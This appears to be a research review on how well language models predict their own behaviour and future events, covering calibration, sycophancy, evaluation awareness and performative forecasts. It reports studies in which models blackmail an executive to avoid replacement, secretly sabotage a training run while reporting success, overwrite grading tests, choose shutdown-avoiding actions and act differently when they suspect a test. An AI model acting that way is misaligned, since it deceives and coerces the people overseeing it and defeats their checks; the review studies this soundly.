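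Llama-3.3-70B appears in two of these studies. Kocielnik and colleagues found a combined correlation of 0.66 between its statements and its behaviour when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. This was one of only two clearly positive results among their 11 models. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour was 0.01. Both figures can be right, because Kocielnik and colleagues mainly varied the model's settings and instructions, while Blandfort and Pawar varied the situation. An instruction to be careful could make a model both describe itself as careful and act more carefully. Its self-reports could still fail to predict which situations make it careless, which is what a developer who wants a warning needs to know.

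Refusals would be good for testing whether a model has real self-knowledge, because they are short, common and easy to measure. Researchers would ask the model to predict its own refusals, and ask a second model to predict the same refusals from the same requests. They would then compare the two models' predictions on requests that the first model refuses only some of the time.

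## How does training distort a model's predictions?

Some errors in models' self-reports come from a lack of information, but training causes others. Post-training can make a model overconfident, pull its forecasts towards what the user seems to expect, and teach it a standard description of itself that it repeats regardless of how it actually behaves. In pre-training, text about AI systems can shape both what a model expects of them and how it behaves.

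### Loss of calibration

In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the finding that post-training harms calibration even when it makes answers more accurate.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same comparison with six open models released in 2024 and 2025. They gave each model multiple-choice exam questions and read off the probability it assigned to each option. Their measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If answers with a probability of 90% are right 70% of the time, the gap for that group is 20 points. These are the averages over the six models:

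| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 6 points |
| Post-trained, with the same plain prompt | 72% | 19 points |
| Post-trained, with the question as a chat message | 73% | 22 points |

The total increase in error ranged from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B. Asking models to state a percentage instead did not help, with an average error of 39 points for base models and 61 for post-trained models in chat format. These figures look especially bad because the researchers asked about all four options, three of them wrong, so a model that agrees with every option does very poorly. Still, they show that the good calibration of a base model's token probabilities does not extend to the confidence it states in writing.

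*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes the loss of calibration to the training objective. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning minimise the log loss, a proper score, so exaggerating confidence does not improve a model's expected score. Training on people's preferences between answers lacks this property. The base and supervised versions of a Mistral model were better calibrated than the version with added preference training.

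Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect. Suppose a base model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and A is right in 60% of such cases. Under the reward formula given earlier, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, the trained model answers A about 92% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 52% to 58%, but the probability it assigns to A no longer matches how often A is right. Benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer also encourage guessing, because even an answer with a 30% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

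Post-training can affect a model's confidence before it reasons differently from its confidence while it reasons. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one small Qwen model on the same maths problems in three ways. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. They paired problems the model would solve with problems it would not, and before it started reasoning, the original model was more confident about the solvable one in 59% of pairs. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 32%, which is below chance. Yet the same model's confidence during its written reasoning was still useful, since taking a vote among only its most confident 10% of solutions raised accuracy from 57% to 63%. A third version, which learned from a larger model's token probabilities, scored highest on the comparison before reasoning (64%),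 but filtering its finished solutions by confidence lowered accuracy.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four frontier models made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. The comparison doesn't show how much of that difference came from post-training.

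Chat-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the user's message to the model's reply, the model's confidence rose by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how they measured it. A user can therefore reduce overconfidence by pasting the model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be correct.

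### Agreement with the user

Preference training can also reward agreement with the user. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons between answers and found that matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be preferred, according to *PARROT* (2025). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also attributes sycophancy to assistants being trained to please.

Even a small reward for agreement shifts the best forecast. Suppose a user expects an event whose true probability is q, and the model's reward for a forecast p is minus its Brier loss plus a bonus of b × p for agreeing. The expected reward is

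−q(1 − q) − (p − q)² + bp

which is highest at p = q + b/2. If q is 0.6 and b is 0.2, the model earns most by forecasting 0.7.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's stated probabilities move towards the user's belief. In one of three tasks, a model read part of a negotiation or other conversation and forecast how it would end; the other two concerned moral and cultural judgements. After supplying a piece of evidence, the researchers asked for a probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a statement that a named person believed the outcome would happen, and with the same belief stated as the user's own ("I believe"). The difference between the last two probabilities shows the effect of attributing the belief to the user rather than to someone else.

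All six models in the main results shifted their forecasts more in response to a user's belief than to a third party's. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, the average extra shift would move a forecast of 50% to about 52%. For the smallest model, a Llama with one billion parameters, it would move the forecast to 76%. GPT-4o mini reacted mostly to there being an opinion at all, rather than to whose it was, since a third party's belief would already move its forecast from 50% to 58%.

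Moving towards a user's opinion can be reasonable, because the user may know something. Atwell and colleagues therefore compared each answer with what Bayes' rule implies from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model first gives an outcome a 40% probability, and estimates that the new evidence is twice as likely if the outcome will happen than if it will not. Its new probability should be 57%. If it gives 65%, it has overreacted, and moving to 75% to agree with the user increases the error. If it gives 45%, moving to 55% reduces the error, but only by luck. The study found that agreeing with the user generally increased the error where models had overreacted to the evidence and reduced it where they had underreacted.

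*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that much apparent sycophancy is ordinary conditioning on the prompt. Models often moved towards an asserted answer even when the prompt didn't present it as the user's belief, and they moved further when the source seemed reliable. When a reliable source contradicted the user, they more often agreed with the source. The paper leaves open whether some of the agreement is an attempt to accommodate the user. Either way, a forecaster who wants an independent estimate has reason to leave their own expectation out of the prompt.

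### Learned self-descriptions

Suppose developers train two customer-service models to say that they would never reveal a customer's password. The first model never does, but the second reveals it in 20% of conversations in which the caller claims to be a manager. When asked what they would do, both models give the answer they were trained to give. That answer is true only of the first model, and it does not depend on how either model behaves.

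A model's denial that it would behave unsafely is evidence of safety only if a safe model is more likely to give it than an unsafe one. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe. If safe and unsafe models both deny the behaviour 98% of the time, a denial leaves that figure at 90%. If unsafe models denied it only 49% of the time, a denial would raise the figure to about 95%.

Blandfort and Pawar found signs of such a standard answer in their test of forbidden tools. Models almost always denied that they would use the tools, and they gave the same answer when the question named another model. Their self-reports were 42 percentage points too low on average. But when asked which of two situations would lead to more misuse, the models gave answers that correlated with behaviour on this test at 0.21, while direct self-reports showed no correlation. The models evidently had some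 relevant knowledge that the direct question did not bring out, though it may have been knowledge about AI assistants in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that neither pre-training nor preference training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. This explanation fits their results, but they did not trace any answer to particular training data.

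A clearer test would change a model's conduct without changing what it has learned to say about it. Researchers could train one of two copies of a model to give up correct answers more often, using examples that never mention this tendency, and then ask both copies how often they do it. The copies' answers should differ if they are based on each copy's own dispositions, but not if they repeat a memorised description. The researchers would also need an outside model to predict both copies' behaviour, to check that the difference could not be guessed from the questions. Binder and colleagues ran a similar test on short answers, but not on this kind of conduct.

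### Text about AI

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on descriptions of its own behaviour changes that behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. The study trained several of Anthropic's pre-trained models on invented documents about Claude. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another described Claude as never doing it. Neither set included demonstrations of the behaviour it described.

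The researchers then gave the models tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a persuasive product review from a list of specifications, where exaggeration counted as reward hacking. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. In Haiku, a small Claude model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. Not every model followed this pattern. More blatant cheating remained rare. In coding tasks, after light training in answer format, Haiku tried to overwrite the test that graded its work in 0.09% of cases if it had read the first set, and in 0.02% if it had read neither.

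Realistic post-training removed the increase in test overwriting and weakened or eliminated the other effects. But another experiment suggests that the documents' influence could return. After post-training had made reward-seeking reasoning very rare, the researchers put the models in an environment that rewarded hacking. The models trained on the first set of documents then showed substantially more of this reasoning than the others.

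Hu and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. They used about 92 million tokens of one kind of document and 150 million of the other, which is an artificially high concentration, and many of their criteria for reward hacking were vague.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) studied the same effect from the start of pre-training. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model was then given the role of an AI assistant and chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned and served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The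 table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pre-training text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each question in the first column, so those results could partly reflect direct teaching. The positive documents also helped on the new questions in the second column, but the negative ones did not hurt there.

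The difference persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained only on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on positive documents. But the model also trained on negative documents ended up less misaligned than the one trained only on ordinary text, so more bad examples in pre-training don't always produce a worse assistant. Adding positive documents only in the last 1% of base training gave most of the benefit.

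These models were small, had one training run each, and answered questions with two options. The test also can't separate a model's predictions from its own behaviour, because a base model that chooses for "an AI assistant" is predicting what that character would do. Hu and colleagues provide better evidence about behaviour, since their models wrote the reviews and the code. A model trained on such documents would presumably also predict different behaviour from other AI systems, but neither study tested such predictions.

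### What the remedies correct

The most direct way to address calibration loss is to train the model on resolved outcomes with a proper scoring rule. The closest evidence for this comes from questions with known answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised training restored calibration in Qwen3 models whose post-training had ended with reinforcement learning. After the supervised training, the average calibration error was 3.4 points, compared with 13.5 for a version that received more reinforcement learning. Future events are harder to predict, and their outcomes take time to arrive.

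In principle, a proper score also removes the incentive to agree with the user, if it is the whole reward. In the earlier formula, the best forecast is q only if b is zero. The training data would also need to include users whose opinions are often wrong, so that the model learns how much weight to give a user's opinion.

Atwell and colleagues tried a related method that needs no outcomes. They trained the one-billion-parameter Llama on its own answers that best followed Bayes' rule. The extra shift towards an opinion when it came from the user fell by about 90%, but the model started to shift almost as far for a third party's opinion. Its total shift towards the stated opinion fell by only a third, and rose when the researchers averaged several answers per question.

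Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without changing the model. If events that a model rates at 80% happen 55% of the time, the user replaces 80% with 55%. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), this reduced GPT-5-mini's calibration error from 33 points to about 3 on a task about humour in edited headlines. But the Brier loss fell only from 0.337 to 0.235, so the corrected probabilities were not much more informative than answering 50% every time, which gives a loss of 0.25.

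Recalibration is more useful when a model generally gives higher probabilities to likelier outcomes. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because the problem was already solved or badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled only 9, or 10%. Its Brier loss was 0.35, worse than answering 50% every time. Still, it settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70.

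A correction based on this record would replace forecasts of 80–89% with about 38%, though only eight problems fell in that range. The model also chose the problems itself, which favours problems whose difficulty an imperfectly calibrated forecaster has underestimated, though it would not make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident.

Recalibration does little to reduce a model's tendency to agree with the user. Atwell and colleagues corrected each model's initial probabilities and adjusted the later ones to match, but the extra shift toward an opinion when the user, rather than someone else, held it was almost unchanged. This follows from the method, which multiplies the odds by the same factor whoever holds the opinion.

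Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show what post-training changed, as in the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pre-trained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. If the denial appears only after post-training, it may be a learned self-description. The comparison can't remove the influence of pre-training text, because the base model was trained on that text too. Tice and colleagues' base models ranged from 9% to 51% on the same questions, so none of them is a neutral reference. Detecting that influence requires models trained on different text, and each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips.

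### Why repairs may not reach self-prediction

A model that learns from resolved elections and interest-rate decisions learns how public evidence relates to public outcomes, but those outcomes contain no record of how often the model gives in to pressure. Good calibration may not carry over even from one kind of scientific question to another. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of 3 points on multiple-choice questions about mechanisms, but every model, including GPT-5.4, had an error of at least 16 points when judging whether a future advance was feasible.

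A correction fitted to public events could make a model's predictions of its own behaviour worse. Suppose a model overestimates the chance of dramatic events, so that its forecasts of 20% come true 10% of the time. The correction would lower those forecasts to 10%. If the same model predicts that it will break a rule in 20% of cases but breaks it in 40%, the correction would also lower that prediction to 10%, further from the true rate.

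Recalibration also cannot recover distinctions that are missing from the model's stated probabilities. If the model gives 0% for every situation, recalibration replaces every zero with the same number, so the situations remain unranked. Correcting self-predictions requires measuring the model's own behaviour, and fine-tuning on those measurements can change that behaviour again.

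## How does the wording of a scenario change the prediction?

A model can give different probabilities for the same events if a user describes them differently. One reason is that a description is also evidence about who wrote it and why. An account of a man finding a gun in his late father's desk could come from a police report or from the first chapter of a thriller, in which case somebody will probably fire the gun later.

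Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to such an account being fiction, and that a dramatic act follows in 90% of fiction and 10% of reports. It then predicts the act with probability

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

The user now adds a case number, a street address and a dull inventory of the desk. If these details lower the chance of fiction to 20%, the prediction falls to

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26

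The inventory is irrelevant to whether the man will shoot anyone, but it lowers the forecast because the added details are about nine times as probable in a report as in a story. Both forecasts are correct for a model that predicts documents, but 10% is the right answer for a user who wants to know what happens in real cases.

### What a model may infer instead

One way a predictor could misread a scenario, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is by treating it as fiction. A post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be serious or an April Fools' joke. They suggest adding observations, such as the post still being online days later, other people's technical reviews, and cryptographically signed statements from researchers who have checked the book. They expect the problem to become minor once users can condition on enough kinds of evidence. In a plain prompt,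 however, the same endorsements could appear in a parody.

A very improbable scenario may still look like an invented prompt. Users could try to hide this, for instance by training a second model to recognise prompts and discarding any scenario it catches. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work, because some things are easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody is known to have factored. A model could check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but a user inventing a future in which someone has found the factors could not supply the right pair. The user could leave such details out, but would find it hard to be sure that none remained.

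A model could instead detect that its input is a prompt and still predict what would follow if the scenario were genuine. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but are unsure whether training would produce such a model. Even then, the model might predict that the text comes from a published collection of prompts, unless developers remove such collections from the training data. Hubinger and colleagues expect AI companies to work on the problem anyway, since a model that only extends its users' prompts is of little use.

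Contradictory details cause a similar difficulty. If a video subtly violates the laws of physics, the best explanation may be that it comes from an animated film. A second AI could generate more consistent scenarios, but the predictor might detect that AI's work and start predicting its output instead of the real world. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest conditioning on a classifier's result, such as the detection of a dog in an image, so that the user doesn't have to supply an image that might contain mistakes.

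A premise can also be consistent but very improbable. Suppose a bakery's annual report states that sales rose a hundredfold. If one bakery in a million really grows that fast, and one in ten thousand publishes a false figure of that size, the figure is 100 times more likely to be false than true. A good predictor will therefore predict a correction or a fraud investigation, even if the user wanted to know how a bakery copes with rapid growth. Similarly, a model may infer that a hostile AI wrote a text that seems too good for any human author.

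Developers could filter the training data to remove information that makes the premise implausible, but the model might then learn to predict the filter. More reassuringly, Hubinger and colleagues note that a model given unusually advanced research with today's date might infer a world in which the field has simply progressed further, which would limit how strange its explanation becomes.

Improbable premises can also change how the simulated people in a scenario behave. If a company used a model to simulate an interview with Bill Gates and followed his advice, the simulated Gates might notice from the questions that he was running a company he had never heard of and conclude that he was in a simulation. It is unclear what he would do next. Hubinger and colleagues recommend premises that would not make a real person suspicious.

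### Stories and direct questions

If models treat scenarios as documents with authors, asking for a story should produce different forecasts from asking a question. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data officially ended in September 2021. They asked the models directly which nominees would win at the 2022 Academy Awards, and also asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the real winner in 100 attempts.

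| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference arises because GPT-4 often didn't name a single person when asked directly. For Best Actor, it named one person in only about 26 of 100 attempts, and 19 of those named Will Smith, who won. Counting only those attempts, its accuracy was about 73%, much closer to the 97% it reached with stories. For Best Actress, the same correction raises its accuracy only from 13% to about 22%. Story prompts also produce definite answers when the model is wrong. GPT-3.5's stories gave Best Supporting Actor to J. K. Simmons 83% of the time, but Troy Kotsur won.

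GPT-4's training data may also include some text from after its official cutoff date. Pham and Cunningham tested this by asking for things nobody could have predicted, such as winning lottery numbers, and neither model gave correct answers. This makes a leak less likely, but the training data could still include text about the Oscars.

The choice of narrator mattered too. When the prompt had an unnamed economist tell students the monthly inflation rates for the coming year, GPT-4's figures were mostly wrong. When it had Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, give a speech instead, the range of figures always included what consumers expected at the time, as measured by a University of Michigan survey. But the range was wide, from 2.5% to 6.25% for October 2021. The two prompts also differed in their dates and subject, so the speaker may not explain the whole change. Telling GPT-4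 beforehand about Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Powell's figures lower and less accurate.

Later models generally forecast worse in stories than when asked directly. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve models 334 Metaculus questions in both forms, with the same news summaries. Each story was a script in which two well-known forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, talk on the day the question is settled. Lu had to specify that their predictions are always right, because otherwise some scripts had them regretting a wrong one.

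Eleven of the twelve models had a higher Brier loss with the script. The loss rose from 0.135 to 0.199 for OpenAI's o3, and from 0.180 to 0.269 for DeepSeek-V3, which is worse than answering 50% every time. One of the two Qwen models improved, but by so little that it could be chance. On a further 130 questions, both Qwen models did better with the script and the other ten models did worse. The direct prompt also included instructions to consider what might move the forecast up or down and to give a range first, which may account for part of the gap.

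Changes to the instructions alone seem to matter less. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared a plain request for a probability with 37 alternatives, such as instructions to start from the historical frequency of similar events or to simulate a debate. They tested four models from 2024 on the same 100 questions, and none of the alternatives improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

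Two alternatives clearly reduced accuracy. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning raised the Brier loss by 0.030, and an instruction to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one raised it by 0.033. These increases are substantial, since the four models' average losses were between 0.21 and 0.23. The same two instructions also produced the forecasts furthest from 50%, by an average of 20 and 18 percentage points, compared with 13 for the plain request, apparently without giving the models better grounds for the added confidence.

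### Scenarios that look like tests

A model may also infer that a scenario was written to test it, which is called evaluation awareness. This can affect its prediction differently from a belief that the text is fiction. A crime is a likely continuation of a thriller, but in a test of an AI assistant the most probable continuation may be that the assistant behaves well.

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment" in which models acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails reveal that an executive is about to replace the model and that he is having an affair. The researchers added details to make blackmail look like the only way to prevent the replacement. For instance, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the chief executive was unreachable. A model that treats a scenario as evidence about who wrote it could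 take so many blocked alternatives as a sign that the scenario is fiction or a test.

In one version, the researchers added a notice telling the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should consider which before acting. They ran this version 500 times with Claude Opus 4.

| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
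| It is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | not given |

The experiment didn't assign Claude Opus 4's beliefs about whether it was being watched. The model stated its belief and made its decision in the same run, and something else may have influenced both, so we can't conclude that it behaved well because it believed it was being watched.

Suppose that 70% of runs begin with cautious reasoning and 30% with urgent reasoning. Cautious runs call the situation a test 90% of the time and lead to blackmail 5% of the time, whatever they call it. Urgent runs call it a test 20% of the time and lead to blackmail 70% of the time, again whatever they call it. The blackmail rates are then

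stated as a test: (0.63 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.70) / 0.69 ≈ 11%

stated as real: (0.07 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.70) / 0.31 ≈ 55%

The split looks much like Anthropic's, although in this example the stated belief has no effect on the decision. A model inclined towards blackmail might also call the situation real to justify blackmailing someone. Anthropic warned that stated reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

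The notice, a few lines that raised the possibility of a test, provides better evidence of an effect because the researchers chose when to add it. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. With it, the overall rate was at most 30%, counting every run in the "neither" group as blackmail. If the rest of the prompt was the same, the notice seems to have prevented most of the blackmail.

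A 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, suggests that the possibility of a test may not explain the earlier result. Stating outright in the prompt that the scenario was an evaluation barely changed Opus 4's behaviour, but it reduced harmful behaviour somewhat in DeepSeek's R1 and strongly in Claude Sonnet 4. The instruction to deliberate may have restrained Opus 4 in the earlier study, or Opus 4 may not have treated the new statement as true.

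*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a similar sentence, which told the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test their behaviour, sharply reduced bias in almost all of them and made them mention testing more often. The paper argues that the models had therefore not been silently treating the original prompts as tests, since the sentence would then have changed nothing. This rules out models that were already certain they were being tested, but not ones that vaguely suspected it. The sentence also hinted that the models should watch their behaviour, and that hint alone could reduce bias.

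Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company, where the models had to run a training experiment they had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro often sabotaged it secretly, for example by replacing a crucial file with zeros and reporting success. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs when it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 when it did not. Lynch and colleagues say that such small numbers are weak evidence either way. They also can't rule out that Gemini's suspicion and sabotage both reflect its recognition of the scenario as a test, since it was both the model most likely to suspect a test and nearly the only one to sabotage the experiment covertly.

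Sorting runs by what a model says has another weakness, because a model may detect that a prompt looks like a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that distinguishes talking to a real user from talking to an evaluator, then used it to separate real chat messages from benchmark questions. Given one random example of each, the pattern ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark questions showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern was a poor predictor of which answers did.

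Artificially strengthening the pattern made models mention testing more often. But the pattern may partly reflect differences in subject and style between chat messages and benchmark questions. It was already present in the base versions of two Olmo models and became clearer after supervised fine-tuning. Its presence in base models makes sense, because a text predictor has to recognise an exam question to continue it correctly.

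A model may behave differently in tests without trying to deceive anyone. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has accidentally learned to respond to features of tests from one that uses those features to pursue different aims in different settings, though both behave the same during a test.

### Checking how much the wording matters

A developer can measure the effect of wording by describing the same facts in several ways and comparing the model's predictions. Suppose the model has to predict whether an AI agent will exceed a $100 refund limit when a customer asks three times for $250 and no manager is available. The developer writes five versions containing exactly these facts and runs each 100 times.

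| Version | Runs in which the agent exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| Incident log | 14% |
| The same log with the facts in another order | 17% |
| Email thread | 22% |
| Short story | 58% |
| Exercise in a training manual | 9% |

The developer should report an average of 24% and a range of 9% to 58%. With 100 runs per version, the standard error of each figure is at most 5 points, so chance can't explain a spread this wide. Another model might also average 24% but range only from 21% to 27%, and its prediction would depend much less on the question's wording.

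The versions must contain the same facts. People who haven't seen the original list can check this by answering the same factual questions about each version. The developer should also write all the versions before running any of them. Lynch and colleagues found their scenarios by searching for interesting failures and adjusting the details to particular models, and they warn that differences in rates between models may partly reflect that search. The question should stay the same across versions, since even changing "you" to "AI agents in general" changes the answer. To test self-prediction, the developer needs to run every version twice, once for the model's prediction and once for its behaviour, because the wording may affect only one of them.

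Averaging over versions does not remove the bias, because the average depends on which versions the developer included. If the agent will work with emails, the 22% from the email thread is more relevant than the 24% average. A narrow range of predictions can also be misleading. If a model gives every version of the story about the gun a 70% chance of being fiction, it will put the chance of a dramatic act at 66% each time, even though such an act follows in only 10% of real cases.

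## What happens when a prediction influences what it predicts?

A prediction is performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, a bank's customers may read a forecast that the bank will fail, withdraw their savings and cause the failure. A model's prediction about the man who finds the gun can't affect what he does, because he never learns of it.

A prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. In *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, a forecast that someone has a high risk of unemployment helps to make them unemployed. A forecast that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can instead raise that risk, because a hospital may then treat the patient as less urgent.

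### Fixed points

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p for some event, and publication makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 20% makes the event 40% likely, and a forecast of 90% makes it 75% likely. Only one forecast is still correct after people have read it:

p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so p = 0.6

A forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it is called a fixed point, and there can be several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Each would be accurate, but the bank's owners would care which one was published.

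At least one fixed point, a forecast that equals the probability it produces, exists whenever the true probability changes smoothly with the forecast. If the probability jumps, there may be none. Suppose an accident has an 80% chance of happening if officials do nothing and a 10% chance if they intervene, and they intervene only when the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast up to 50% is too low, and any higher forecast is too high.

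An accurate forecast can also do harm. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of survival, doctors therefore withhold a demanding treatment, and 30% survive. If 50% would have survived with the treatment, the forecast was accurate but led to avoidable deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that medical models can harm patients in this way while continuing to predict well.

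### Why a proper score rewards the wrong forecast

In the earlier formula for the expected Brier loss, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², the forecaster controlled only the error term, (p − q)². If q depends on p, the forecaster also controls the first term, which is smaller when the event is more predictable. With q = 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected loss simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p.

| Forecast | True probability | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from error | Total |
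|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The best-scoring forecast is therefore 100%, although the event then happens only 80% of the time. The log loss rules out false certainty, but its best-scoring forecast is still too high. That forecast is about 82%, which makes the event about 71% likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem. For any such rule and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, they construct a case where that is the only fixed point but another forecast scores better. They also show that such cases are the norm under fairly mild assumptions. This happens because a small step away from a fixed point reduces accuracy very little, since the error is squared, but increases predictability in proportion to the step. In the example,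 moving the forecast from 0.60 to 0.61 gains about 40 times as much as it loses.

The bank run shows how bad the result can be. With the Brier loss, a forecast of 100% scores best, and it makes a run 94.6% likely. A forecast of 0% would score slightly worse, but a run would then be only 8.1% likely.

For events with two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can create a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. But the penalties become impractical, because the rule must penalize an error near one probability vastly more than the same error near another. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the forecast arbitrarily close. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, roughly the effect of shifting 7 percentage points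 from one outcome to another.

### Forecasts of the model's own actions

A language model's next word depends on everything in its context, including any forecast it has made about its own behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a certain request in 30% of fresh conversations, but in 90% of conversations that already contain its forecast that it will refuse and 10% of those that contain its forecast that it will comply. Each forecast is then right 90% of the time. This accuracy could mislead a developer about how well the model predicts its behaviour in fresh conversations, where the forecast of refusal would be right only 30% of the time.

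Developers can test whether a forecast influences a model's behaviour by inserting a forecast chosen by coin flip. If the behaviour varies with the coin flip, the forecast is causing the difference. Making the forecast in a separate conversation prevents this influence, unless the forecast reaches the model another way, such as through an agent's saved notes.

### A model's own words as evidence

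A model can also mislead itself without forecasting its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records, opening a box always reveals a prize.

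When the model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the real chance is 50%. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice is not evidence of where the prize is. In the earlier terms of observing and intervening, P(prize | box 1 opened) is 1, while P(prize | do(open box 1)) is 0.5.

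The error can persist even when the model sees the results of its choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitating this expert starts with a 20% probability that machine 3 is the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability should fall to about 8%, but if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it rises to 33%. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three simulated runs with this error, and came to favour the right one in all three runs without it.

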